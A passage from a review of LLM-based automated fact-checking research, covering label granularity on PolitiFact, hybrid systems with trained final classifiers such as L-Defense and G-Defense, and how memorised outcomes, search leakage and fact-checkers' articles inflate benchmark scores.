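It is hard to tell whether newer models hallucinate less in fact verification, because the studies measure different things. *CANDY* (2025) examined LLMs' explanations for Chinese fact-checks and found that invented facts were the most common flaw. On claims too recent to be in the training data, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-Plus had fabrication rates above 40%. Larger models such as GPT-4o also had a strong tendency to fabricate.

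GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did much better, with unsupported statements in 6% of their reasoning paths. But their prompts included the complete study, and Ghafoor and colleagues counted only explanations with the right verdict. The models in *CANDY* seem to have lacked direct evidence for many claims, and the results cover flawed explanations generally. Zhang and Gao's counts suggest that access to evidence alone can greatly reduce hallucination, since both methods that searched during reasoning produced fewer invented facts than chain of thought with the same GPT-3.5 model. The difference between 40% and 6% could therefore come from the evidence, the newer models or the way of counting. To separate these effects, researchers would have to run old and new models on the same recent claims, with and without evidence, and check the reasoning behind wrong verdicts as well as right ones.

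## From reasoning to a label: why a trained final classifier helps

Better reasoning often didn't produce the right label, as GPT-3.5's verdict on the N95 claim and HiSS's remaining errors showed. After reasoning about the facts, the model still has to choose one of the dataset's labels. The facts alone don't determine that choice, because the boundaries between labels are editorial conventions, which a dataset records mainly in its labelled examples.

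Hybrid systems give this last step to a small model trained on those examples. In the two papers that test this choice most directly, replacing the trained model with GPT-3.5 lowered macro F1 by 13 to 30 points.

### The same claims with two, three and five labels

PolitiFact's definitions of neighbouring labels differ only slightly. A "mostly true" statement is accurate but needs clarification or additional information. A "half true" one is partly accurate but leaves out important details or takes things out of context, and a "mostly false" one contains some truth but ignores critical facts. Anyone applying these definitions to the Trump ad has to decide whether the Japanese context of the second clip is additional information, an important detail or a critical fact. Thousands of earlier rulings might help with that decision, but the definitions don't.

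Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues, in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025), measured how scores change with the number of labels. They collected 17,856 statements by public figures that PolitiFact rated between 2007 and January 2024. They merged "pants on fire" with "false", because ridiculousness is not a degree of truth, leaving five labels. For a three-label version, they also merged "true" with "mostly true" and "false" with "mostly false". For a two-label version, they also counted half-true claims as true.

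They prompted Llama 3 models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters with one worked example per label. Each model wrote its reasoning, then a verdict, then a short explanation. The evidence for each claim was up to ten search results, excluding pages from well-known fact-checking sites. The table gives the results of the strongest model, Llama 3.3 70B, in per cent.

| Labels | Macro F1 from guessing | Macro F1, no search | Macro F1, with search | Accuracy, with search | Accuracy of always choosing the commonest label |
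|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 20.0 | 31.4 | 35.1 | 40.5 | 29.3 |
| Three | 33.3 | 52.4 | 55.0 | 58.9 | 47.3 |
| Two | 50.0 | 72.2 | 74.7 | 73.4 | 52.7 |

Some of the fall is arithmetic, since a guess is right less often when there are more labels. A rough correction is to ask how much of the distance between guessing and a perfect score the model covered:

share of distance covered = (score − guessing) / (100 − guessing)

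With search, this is 49% for two labels, 33% for three and 19% for five, so the finer scales are harder even after allowing for chance.

Llama labeled about 73% of claims correctly with two labels and about 40% with five. If the claims it got right with five labels were also among those it got right with two, about 33% of claims had the right general verdict but the wrong degree of truth, compared with 27% that had the wrong general verdict. This estimate is rough because Llama judged the claims on each scale in a separate run.

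Search added only about three points on each scale. Using the largest model instead of the smallest added 9 to 16 points, but even the largest was far from reliable on the five-label scale.

The model's arguments didn't get worse as its labels became less accurate. Sahitaj and colleagues scored the output with TIGERScore, an evaluation model that finds errors in a text and subtracts a penalty for each, so 0 is the best score. Llama 3.3 70B scored −1.7 with five labels, −1.9 with three and −1.7 with two, and a statistical test across all the models found no reliable difference between any two scales. TIGERScore isn't given the correct verdict, so a fluent defence of the wrong label can score well. Still, the scores are what one would expect if much of the added difficulty came from choosing the label after the analysis.

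In the same study, Sahitaj and colleagues also trained ModernBERT, a recent encoder that can read long inputs, on the same kind of data. The prompted Llama was more accurate on every scale, which seems to contradict the case for a trained classifier. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and input | Five labels | Three labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained ModernBERT, claim only | 23.9 | 36.3 | 63.7 |
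| Trained ModernBERT, with speaker and context | 28.7 | 44.5 | 62.4 |
| Trained ModernBERT, with search results too | 31.7 | 49.1 | 69.6 |
| Prompted Llama 3.3 70B, with all of these | 35.7 | 57.8 | 72.1 |

(Llama's figures are lower than in the first table, presumably because this comparison used only claims held out from ModernBERT's training.)

ModernBERT is a weak representative of trained models here. With either five or three labels, it did worse than always choosing the most common label when it had no search results, and only about two points better when it had them. It also had to both read the search results and choose the label, whereas in a hybrid system the LLM reads the results and writes arguments, and the trained model only has to interpret those arguments.

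### How L-Defense compares two arguments

The first of L-Defense's three stages uses a RoBERTa encoder, with no LLM, to score every sentence in the raw reports for and against the claim. For the claim that blamed the Obama administration for the N95 mask shortage, the top "true" sentence reported that a Trump administration official blamed mismanagement after the 2009 flu pandemic. The top "false" sentences came from reports accusing Trump of shifting the blame.

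In the second stage, the LLM receives the claim, a label to defend and the ten best sentences for that label, with a warning that they contain noise. It writes a rationale of under 200 words. The system does this once for "true" and once for "false", so the LLM never has to decide which is right.

In the third stage, a larger RoBERTa reads the claim, the "false" argument and the "true" argument as one text and turns them into a vector v. A small network then converts v into a probability for each label:

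p = softmax(MLP(v))

MLP is the small network that outputs one number per label, and softmax rescales those numbers so that they add up to one. Training raises the probability of the fact-checker's label. For the N95 claim, the most probable label was "half", which is correct.

On LIAR-RAW, the first stage trains on only three labels, with pants-fire, false and barely-true merged into one and mostly-true merged with true. The LLM argues for only two labels. The final classifier therefore has to make all the finer distinctions in the six-label scale.

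Wang and colleagues assume that the correct side will produce the better argument. To check this, they had ChatGPT rate the arguments about RAWFC's test claims from 1 to 5. "Lead" in the table is the "true" argument's rating minus the "false" argument's.

| Fact-checker's label | Informativeness, "false" argument | Informativeness, "true" argument | Lead | Soundness, "false" argument | Soundness, "true" argument | Lead |
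|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 4.06 | 3.95 | −0.11 | 4.21 | 3.88 | −0.33 |
| Half | 3.98 | 4.28 | +0.30 | 4.09 | 4.10 | +0.01 |
| True | 3.85 | 4.46 | +0.61 | 3.92 | 4.45 | +0.53 |

The assumption holds on average, but the table also shows why the comparison needs training. For half-true claims, the "true" argument is rated 0.30 points more informative on average, so a judge that chose the more informative side would call the average half-true claim true. A judge that had seen labelled examples could learn that a small lead for "true" usually means "half". If it placed its boundaries midway between the averages, it would answer "half" for leads between about 0.1 and 0.45. RoBERTa's input is the arguments, not these ratings, so its actual rule is unknown, but no instruction in a prompt would reveal where such boundaries lie.

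The classifier can't make up for missing evidence. Snopes rated as "half" a claim that a Harvard study proved Apple slows down old iPhones to sell new ones. Some updates did slow phones with worn batteries, but Apple's stated reason was to prevent sudden shutdowns. L-Defense's arguments didn't mention batteries. In its argument for "false", the LLM dismissed the selected sentences as unrelated, and RoBERTa labelled the claim false. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the system's errors on RAWFC to poor sentence selection of this kind.

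Wang and colleagues tested the LLaMA 2 version of L-Defense on RAWFC, changing one part at a time to measure what each stage adds.

| Version | Macro F1 on RAWFC |
|---|---|
| First stage alone, used as a classifier | 50.7 |
| RoBERTa reads the selected sentences instead of arguments | 51.8 |
| Arguments written without an assigned label | 56.0 |
| Complete system | 60.1 |

The arguments raise accuracy by about eight points over the sentences they came from, or 16 more claims labelled correctly out of 200. Assigning the LLM a side raises accuracy by about four points.

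These scores are probably a little high. Wang and colleagues report the best of ten runs, and the best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. G-Defense's scores on RAWFC have a standard deviation of 1.2 points across runs. If L-Defense's vary as much, reporting the best run added almost two points. Another team reran the LLaMA 2 version and got about 56% on RAWFC and 29% on LIAR-RAW, compared with the published 60% and 31%.

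### Sub-claims and dependencies in G-Defense

L-Defense writes one pair of arguments for the whole claim, so the arguments for a long claim can cover only one of its parts. G-Defense writes a pair for each sub-claim. By default, GPT-3.5 splits every claim into at least two sub-claims and lists the dependencies between them, and the system retrieves the five sentences whose embeddings are closest to each sub-claim.

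The system then describes the result in plain text. It lists the claim as node 0 and the sub-claims as numbered nodes with their arguments, and adds sentences such as "Node 3 is connected to nodes 1 and 2 by incoming edges." The trained judge, Flan-T5, takes this text as input and outputs one label for the claim.

One RAWFC claim is that Congress passed the 22nd Amendment to "make sure President Franklin D. Roosevelt did not get re-elected". G-Defense split the claim into two sub-claims, one about the amendment's passage and one about its purpose. Arguments on both sides of the first included the fact that Congress passed the amendment in 1947. For the second, even the argument meant to defend the claim described the amendment as a limit on all future presidents. Roosevelt had died in 1945. The judge labeled the claim "half", as Snopes had.

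An LLM often fails in this way when it has to defend a claim it has no evidence for. LLaDA often did the same when Devasier forced it to justify wrong verdicts. Wang and colleagues see this as a strength of their method, because a trained judge can learn that a failed defence is a sign that the sub-claim is false.

G-Defense's explanations are less informative about the verdict than they look. Users see a diagram that marks each sub-claim as true or false, but the LLM assigns those marks after the judge has labelled the claim, using a prompt that includes the label. The diagram may therefore make a wrong verdict look as well supported as a right one.

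Wang and colleagues also removed G-Defense's components one at a time. The table gives macro F1 in per cent.

| Version of G-Defense | RAWFC | LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 65.65 | 32.09 |
| Without the dependencies between sub-claims | 63.40 | 30.60 |
| Without sub-claims | 56.10 | 28.52 |
| One explanation per sub-claim instead of two opposed ones | 55.94 | 29.46 |
| Without retrieved evidence | 55.76 | 29.30 |
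| GPT-3.5 as the judge | 47.68 | 19.45 |

The complete system's score on RAWFC is higher than its average over three runs (64.31), so it seems to come from a good run. With the dependencies removed, the system got about four fewer claims right out of 200, too small a difference to show that the graph itself helps. With the sub-claims removed, it got about 19 fewer right. Splitting helped most when a claim had three or more parts, as more than half of the test claims do, and slightly worsened results on RAWFC claims with only two.

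Without sub-claims, G-Defense is close to L-Defense with a different sentence selector and judge. In this form it scores 56.10, about the same as the 56% from the independent rerun of L-Defense, which is another reason to think L-Defense typically scores below its published result.

### GPT-3.5 in place of the trained judge

In both systems, performance dropped most when the trained judge was replaced with GPT-3.5, which read the same arguments and chose a label. The next table adds averaged recall, which on RAWFC can be converted to the number of correctly labelled claims, and GPT-3.5's results when it read only the claim.

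| Judge and input | RAWFC, macro F1 | RAWFC, averaged recall | RAWFC, correct of 200 | LIAR-RAW, macro F1 | LIAR-RAW, averaged recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Defense, trained RoBERTa | 60.12 | 60.00 | 120 | 31.40 | 31.71 |
| L-Defense, GPT-3.5 | 29.71 | 38.88 | 78 | not tested | not tested |
| G-Defense, trained Flan-T5 | 65.65 | 65.54 | 131 | 32.09 | 32.09 |
| G-Defense, GPT-3.5 | 47.68 | 51.48 | 103 | 19.45 | 25.13 |
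| GPT-3.5, claim only | 44.43 | 48.62 | 97 | 25.11 | 27.33 |

The losses on RAWFC, 42 and 28 claims, are too large to be due to chance. Even if the two judges had never been wrong on the same claim, the smaller gap would still be more than two standard errors.

GPT-3.5 gained little or nothing from the arguments. With L-Defense's pair of arguments, it got 19 fewer claims right than with the claim alone and barely beat guessing. With G-Defense's sub-claims and arguments, it did slightly better than with the claim alone on RAWFC and worse on LIAR-RAW. RoBERTa and Flan-T5 learned to use the arguments, so the arguments contained useful information, but GPT-3.5 couldn't turn them into the right labels.

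The drop looks larger in macro F1 than in the count of correct claims. L-Defense's macro F1 fell by 30 points and its averaged recall by 21. A macro F1 so far below recall means that GPT-3.5 overused some labels and neglected others, as one would expect from a model that hasn't learned the label scale.

Changing the LLM that writes the arguments matters much less. L-Defense scored 60.12 on RAWFC with LLaMA 2 7B and 61.20 with GPT-3.5. Replacing GPT-3.5 with Llama 3.1 8B lowered G-Defense's score by three to four points on RAWFC and raised it by about one point on LIAR-RAW.

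The ablation doesn't isolate the effect of training, however, because it also changes the model. A cleaner test would compare the same model before and after training. GPT-3.5 may also have had a poor prompt. G-Defense's question to Flan-T5 lists the permitted labels but doesn't define them. If GPT-3.5 received the same question, it wasn't told that RAWFC's "half" label includes unproven claims. Adding definitions or a few examples to the prompt might recover part of the loss.

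The trained judges do much better than GPT-3.5 without such training, but Flan-T5 still reached only 32% on six labels after training on 10,065 labelled LIAR-RAW claims. Either the reports don't contain the information that separates neighbouring labels, or PolitiFact's decisions are too inconsistent for a model to learn the boundaries from examples.

### RAFTS and labelled examples in the prompt

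RAFTS, in which an untrained LLM weighs the two arguments it has written itself, shows how far a judge can get without training.

To teach the LLM the label scale, RAFTS puts up to ten similar training claims in the prompt as examples, dropping any with a cosine similarity below 0.5. Each example gives a claim, its two arguments and its label. The new claim comes last, with its own two arguments and a blank for the label. Yue and colleagues chose this design because the criteria behind labels vary by subject, and it allows claims on different subjects to have entirely different examples.

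The prompt also lets the LLM write that a side has no case. For a claim that Facebook bans users from posting the Lord's Prayer, the LLM wrote that it was "challenging to construct" a supporting argument because neither document mentioned such a policy. That answer is more useful to a judge than a confident defence of the claim would have been.

With GPT-3.5 as the LLM, RAFTS got about 105 RAWFC claims right. That is 27 more than models from the same family got as L-Defense's untrained judge, but only two more than they got as G-Defense's, and 15 to 26 fewer than the trained judges got. On LIAR, its recall of 37.9% is well above that of any trained judge, though the test claims may not have been the same. So labelled examples seem to replace some of the training, but RAFTS also uses Wikipedia where the other systems use raw reports, which may account for part of the difference.

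The LIAR result also depends on the LLM. With Mistral 7B, recall on LIAR fell to 30.5%, about the same as CofCED's. Its F1, computed from averaged precision and recall, was still 40.8%, close to GPT-3.5's 42.0%, because its averaged precision was 61.6%. A smaller model may be less able to infer a six-step scale from ten examples.

Similar precedents can also let the LLM copy a label without weighing arguments. Politicians repeat each other's talking points, and PolitiFact rates some of them more than once, so the nearest training claim may be almost the same as the new one.

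Yue and colleagues also tested RAFTS on ANTiVax, a set of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines with only two labels. Its recall was 90.8% on ANTiVax, 52.6% on RAWFC, which has three labels, and 37.9% on LIAR, which has six. The datasets differ in much more than their labels, but scores were higher with fewer labels, as in Sahitaj and colleagues' results.

### The 0.88 on RAWFC

The largest reported gap between a trained and a prompted judge comes from *Improving the fact-checking performance of language models* (Kumar, Mazumder and colleagues, 2025), another version of the study published as *Entailed Opinion Matters*. RoBERTa, trained on the justifications that Llama 3.1 8B had written for each side, scored 0.88 on RAWFC, while Llama scored 0.35 when prompted with its own justifications.

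The table gives macro F1 for the best trained model and for prompted Llama as the input gets richer.

| Input | Trained, RAWFC | Trained, LIAR-RAW | Prompted Llama, RAWFC | Prompted Llama, LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.46 | 0.24 | not tested | not tested |
| Evidence sentences | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| An LLM's summary of claim and evidence | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Two justifications | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

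The results in the first three rows are similar to others in the literature. Those in the last row are highly unusual, especially on LIAR-RAW, where the best macro F1 among systems that read raw reports has stayed near 0.3 for four years.

One possible reason is the evidence, which Kumar and colleagues call "gold" without defining the term. By their counts, some LIAR-RAW claims have no evidence sentences, yet every claim in the dataset has at least one non-empty report. So the evidence must be a selection from the reports, most likely the sentences that Yang and colleagues marked with the help of the fact-checker's article.

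That advantage probably explains only a little of the 0.88. Models trained directly on the same sentences scored 0.30 on LIAR-RAW and 0.66 on RAWFC, where G-Defense achieves about the same with its own selection. Something in the justifications added another 22 to 24 points.

A second possible reason is that Llama may have been given the fact-checker's verdict before it wrote the text from which RoBERTa had to predict that verdict. In the appendix to Kumar and colleagues' paper, the prompt that asks Llama whether a sentence supports or refutes the claim contains the line "Label for Claim", followed by a slot for a label. The justification prompts assign "True" to one side and "False" to the other, then tell the model not to mention a label, again with a slot for its name. Llama would have had the verdict if the program filled these slots with it. The summary prompt has no such slot, and the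 summaries brought only a small gain.

A leak of this kind would also explain why the trained encoder still scored 0.48 on LIAR-RAW claims without evidence, twice the 0.24 that an encoder scored on the whole test set when given only the claim. The score could also be explained without a leak, since Llama may have memorized some of PolitiFact's articles, and the claims without evidence may be easier than average. But Llama also used its own knowledge for claims without evidence when it wrote summaries, and no model trained on summaries scored above 0.32 on LIAR-RAW as a whole.

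Comparing the two sides doesn't seem essential either. The encoder scored 0.77 on RAWFC with only the refuting justification and 0.80 with only the supporting one. Both scores are far above those of any system that selects its own evidence from the raw reports. A single justification therefore reveals much about the label. It may do so through its tone, since Kumar and colleagues found that for true claims the encoder's attention concentrated on phrases like "supported by multiple sources". The tone could reflect a leaked label or the LLM's honest assessment of the evidence.

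Other results are evidence against a simple leak. Prompted LLMs did badly with the same justifications, so the label can't have been stated openly in the text, although a model could still learn to detect faint traces of it during training. Mistral, trained on its own justifications, scored at most 0.29 on LIAR-RAW and 0.58 on RAWFC, no better than with summaries. If every LLM had received the right answer, all of them should have improved. On the multilingual X-Fact, where Kumar and colleagues collected evidence from linked web pages, their best result was 0.46, compared with 0.42 for an earlier system. Checking the code that fills the slots would settle whether the label leaked.

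Until then, the 0.88 is poor evidence of how well the method would work on a new claim. The test used 200 claims, evidence that was probably chosen for its similarity to the fact-check, and arguments by a model that may have known the verdict. The gap between 0.88 and 0.35 is also poor evidence of how much a trained judge adds.

### Newer judges and simpler labels

The GPT-3.5 versions used as judges in L-Defense and G-Defense date from June 2023 and January 2024. Using an old model keeps newer LLMs from inflating the framework's overall scores, but in the ablation of the judge, a weak replacement makes the trained judge look more necessary. A current model might evaluate the same arguments much better.

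Prompted judges already do well when the labels describe how a text relates to a claim. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) tested three small LLMs on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims labelled "support", "contradict" or "not enough evidence". It compared them with DeBERTa, an encoder trained for natural language inference on general datasets but not on these claims. Every model read the same five sentences from the source document. The study also tested a rule that answers "support" or "contradict" only if the LLM and DeBERTa agree, and "not enough evidence" otherwise. The table gives macro F1.

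| LLM | LLM alone | Combined with DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 0.60 |

DeBERTa alone scored 0.32. A prompt can define these three labels in a sentence each, which may be why the LLMs needed no training on the task. The boundary between "mostly true" and "half true" is hard to define so briefly. The test may also have been easier than it looks, because all the "contradict" claims came from SciFact and all the "not enough evidence" claims came from CliniFact, a clinical dataset. A model could have scored higher by recognising the source.

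DeBERTa scored low largely because of where Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues set its threshold. They added up its evidence for and against each claim, converted the two totals into shares, and answered "support" or "contradict" when one share reached 52%. The answer was "not enough evidence" only if both shares fell between 48% and 52%. They had tuned this threshold on 166 SciFact claims, none of which had the label "not enough evidence", while half of the test claims did.

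## Memorised claims and published fact-checks

A system can also get a label right because someone has already published it. Nearly every benchmark of real claims comes from fact-checking sites, whose verdicts have been online for years. These verdicts can reach an LLM through its search results or its training data, which may include the fact-check itself or later news that settled the claim. Neither source is available for a new claim, so a score that depends on them overstates how well the system would do on one.

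The accepted verdict on a claim can also change over time. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) give the example of the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. In April 2020, Facebook was removing posts that made this claim, but it allowed them again from 27 May 2021. An LLM that labels the claim today can draw on a year of debate that no fact-checker could have read in April 2020.

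### Hiding the names in a claim

Lu and Setiawan tried to measure how much an LLM relies on memorised outcomes. They prompted Qwen3-14B to judge, without any evidence, whether each of 2,554 AVeriTeC claims labelled supported or refuted was true. Then they replaced the names of people, places and dates with placeholders and repeated the test. They reasoned that a model judging claims by their content should answer much as before, while a model relying on memory would lose the details it used to recall the event.

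Qwen labelled 42% of the true claims as true in their original wording, but only 13% when the names were hidden. Its accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, because it also labelled more of the false claims correctly, and these made up two thirds of the set.

Hiding names also removes information that a checker needs even when it has not memorised the claims, so Lu and Setiawan ran the same test on GPT-2-XL as a control. The training text of this OpenAI model ends in 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. GPT-2-XL recognised more of the true claims after the masking (69%, up from 39%), and Lu and Setiawan conclude that most of Qwen's drop came from memory.

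The control is weak, however. GPT-2-XL classified 61% of the claims correctly, but always answering "false" would have scored 68%, so the model may be unable to use the information in a name. Masking also made some claims nonsensical. The software mislabelled COVID-19 as a person, so a claim about Russia's vaccine became "[GPE_1] has developed a new vaccine to fight [PERSON_1]", which any reader would doubt.

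Lu and Setiawan add that Qwen's confidence fell three times as far on true claims as on false ones. But Qwen had labelled few false claims "true" to begin with, so its confidence in them had less room to fall. Its "true" answers dropped by 69% on true claims and by 59% on false ones, which is not a large difference. Qwen had probably memorised some outcomes, but this test can't show how many.

### Documents that the model writes for its own search

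An LLM's memorised knowledge can also improve a search. Some systems prompt an LLM to write a passage that would address the claim and add it to the query, on the theory that even a partly wrong passage shares vocabulary with the real evidence. Query2doc joins the passage to five copies of the claim and searches with BM25. HyDE averages the embeddings of the claim and the passage.

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, suspected that these passages aren't hypothetical. They ran both methods with seven LLMs on FEVER, SciFact and AVeriTeC, and counted a claim as matched if GPT-4o mini judged that any sentence in its passage followed from the gold evidence. The table gives their results, in per cent, for Query2doc with passages written by GPT-4o mini.

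| Search | FEVER, recall@5 | SciFact, recall@5 | AVeriTeC, macro F1 of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone (all claims) | 31.0 | 51.2 | 32.0 |
| Query2doc, all claims | 36.4 | 55.1 | 32.6 |
| Query2doc, matched claims | 40.5 | 63.3 | 38.3 |
| Query2doc, unmatched claims | 23.8 | 45.9 | 27.6 |

Both methods beat a search for the claim alone on all three datasets, but the gains were consistent only for matched claims. With few exceptions, unmatched claims scored below that search. Depending on the LLM and the method, 69% to 84% of FEVER claims and 37% to 68% of AVeriTeC claims were matched.

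The table's first row covers all claims, so it doesn't show how the ordinary search scores on unmatched claims alone. This weakens the comparison, because unmatched claims may be about obscure subjects that are hard to search for by any method. The matching also removed only near-verbatim copies of the claim. If a claim is true and the LLM rephrases it, the rephrased sentence follows from the gold evidence and counts as a match, whether or not the LLM had memorised anything about the subject. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish a causal link. Their concern is still reasonable, because an LLM asked to write a passage about an event missing from its training data can only guess.

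### Blocking addresses and dates

The simplest safeguard is to remove fact-checking pages from the search results, as HiSS does by keyword. Taken literally, the two keywords Zhang and Gao give, "fact check" and "fact-checking", would miss many such pages. PolitiFact's addresses contain "factchecks" as one word, and the New York Times page they mention as an example has "fact-checks". Their full list was presumably longer. Even a complete list would miss ordinary news stories that report fact-checkers' findings.

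A date limit should catch those stories too, because a page from before the claim can't contain its verdict. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested whether search engines' date filters do this. For each of 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus with answers now known, they set the filter to the day the question opened and collected about a hundred pages.

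A third of the pages Google returned contained later information. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. El Lahib and colleagues found several causes.

- A database of missile launches, first published in 2017, was still adding launches in 2023.
- A 2016 article had a sidebar linking to news from December 2023.
- One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
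- A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without a war, which answered the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

An LLM graded the pages and agreed exactly with human raters 76% of the time, so these rates are approximate. They also cover a hundred pages per question, while a fact-checking system often reads only three to five. Questions from 2025 with at least one page that gave away the answer had 2.6 such pages on average. A short list might leave them out, although a search engine could also rank them first because they are so relevant.

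Pages that get past a date filter despite containing later information can make a model's forecasts much more accurate. El Lahib and colleagues tested a model on 93 questions chosen because they had such leaks, and its Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with the leaking ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. Leaks were also more common for older questions, with later information in 46% of pages for 2021 and 27% for 2025. LIAR's claims go back to 2007, so a date filter would probably work even worse for them.

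A strict date limit creates the opposite problem by removing evidence that did exist at the time. Lu and Setiawan tried to date every page behind AVeriTeC's annotated answers but found no reliable publication date for 60% of the answers. After removing fact-checking sites, they gave Qwen3-14B up to five answers per claim, either from the whole set or only from pages they could date to before the claim.

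| Claims | Number | Accuracy, earlier evidence only | Accuracy, all evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| With some earlier evidence | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% |
| With none | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The full set added 6.3 points overall. Lu and Setiawan treat the 3.1 points in the first row as an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, because the date filter also removed undated pages. The second row is harder to interpret because some of those claims had evidence that appeared later, while others had evidence that already existed but was undated, and their data can't separate the two. On QuanTemp++, a set of claims about numbers, only 4% of the evidence was newer than the claim, and the extra evidence made no difference.

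### Claims newer than the model

Filters can't remove what an LLM learned in training, so researchers also test on claims made after its training data ended. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy was 70% on claims from before 2024 and 49% on the newest claims. *VeriTaS* (2026), a benchmark that adds new claims regularly, also found that models made more errors on claims from after their cut-off. But *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found that accuracy rose after the cut-off, from 73% to 80% for GPT-4o and from 66% to 80% for GPT-3.5. The mix of claims must have changed between the two periods, for instance towards claims that were easier to recognise as false, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of memorisation.

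A newly published claim may also be about an old event. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 901 English claims that fact-checkers published in the last three months of 2025. They asked six LLMs to write a fact-check of each claim from memory, then compared its facts with those in the journalists' article. If three measures of similarity all passed a threshold, they flagged the claim as potentially contaminated for that model. One flagged claim, published on 25 December 2025, was that an English town had cancelled its fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, which had happened in Scarborough in 2022.

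He and colleagues then ran each LLM inside a fact-checking system with access to Google. The last column of the table covers the 154 claims that no measure flagged for any model. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Claims flagged | Macro F1, flagged | Macro F1, other claims | Accuracy on the 154 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.1 | 57.7 | 52.8 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.0 | 56.4 | 46.8 | 49.4 |
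| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 22.9 | 61.1 | 52.5 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 20.1 | 61.2 | 49.9 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3 | 54.8 | 52.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 29.3 | 57.5 | 47.2 | 62.3 |

Every model did better on the flagged claims than on the others, by 2 to 11 points, though the differences for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 could be due to chance. Gemini 3.0 Flash ranked first on the flagged claims and GPT-5.2 on the others.

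He and colleagues describe this as inflation from contamination, but memorised verdicts can't be the main cause. GPT-4o mini's training data ended in October 2023, two years before these claims, yet it had more flagged claims than GPT-5.2, whose data ran to August 2025. The flagged claims seem mostly to concern settled facts. Another was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. He was born in 2006 and senators must be at least thirty, so a model, like a human checker, can reject the claim without having read any fact-check of it. Such claims are probably easier for everyone, which would explain part of the gap.

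The 154 remaining claims were hard even for these fairly recent models. None was as accurate as always answering "refuted", which would have been right on 68% of the claims. The models had much higher macro F1 scores than that baseline (39% to 56%, against 27%) because they correctly labelled some of the true and unsettled claims.

### Removing the fact-checker's analysis

The fact-checker's own article leaks the verdict most directly, and several datasets use it as evidence. *Recon, Answer, Verify* introduces Politi-Fact-Only to measure the effect of this leak. The dataset contains 2,982 PolitiFact claims, split almost evenly among five labels. Three annotators manually removed the commentary from the articles, leaving only the facts.

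In an article about a claim that a photo showed a pile-up in Eminence, Indiana, the annotators cut the remark that an old picture "is being mischaracterized" but kept facts such as where it was really taken, Fort Worth, Texas. The articles became 18% shorter on average. Those on false claims shrank by 25% and those on true claims by 10%, presumably because a refutation takes more explaining.

| System | Macro F1, whole article | Macro F1, commentary removed |
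|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, prompted | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B, prompted | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| RAV with Llama 3.1 70B | 0.45 | 0.38 |

The developers report that the three prompted models lost an average of 22% of macro F1, but that figure matches the average loss of accuracy in percentage points. The models' macro F1 scores fell by between 30% and 66%. Gemma was the best of the three with the whole article and the worst without the commentary, so its verdicts had mostly come from the journalist's conclusion.

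The score of RAV, which questions the evidence step by step, fell much less. But small differences on this test mean little, because a version of RAV that answered its own questions from memory, and so read neither kind of evidence, still scored four points differently on the two versions of the dataset.

Some of the loss may come from deleting reasoning along with the leaked verdicts, because commentary such as "the claim leaves out part of the information" also connects the facts to each other. People could apparently still do the task without it. On a sample of 200 claims, the annotators and PolitiFact agreed well on the labels (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71), although the annotators had done the deleting and may have remembered some verdicts. Checking these claims is still easier than checking a new one, because a journalist has already found the relevant facts.

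### Fifteen models on 6,137 PolitiFact claims

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of LLMs on PolitiFact's full six-label scale. The Association for Computational Linguistics published it in its conference Findings in July 2026. The test covered fifteen models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and 6,137 claims that PolitiFact rated between 2007 and October 2024. Each model was given the claim, who made it and definitions of the six labels, and could also answer "not enough information".

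In a second condition, the models also received summaries of PolitiFact articles. GPT-3.5 had summarised the articles behind 24,451 claims, and an embedding search picked the three, six or nine summaries closest to the claim being checked. The table gives macro F1 for twelve of the configurations.

| Model | Claim only | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | 0.84 |
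| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini with web search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |
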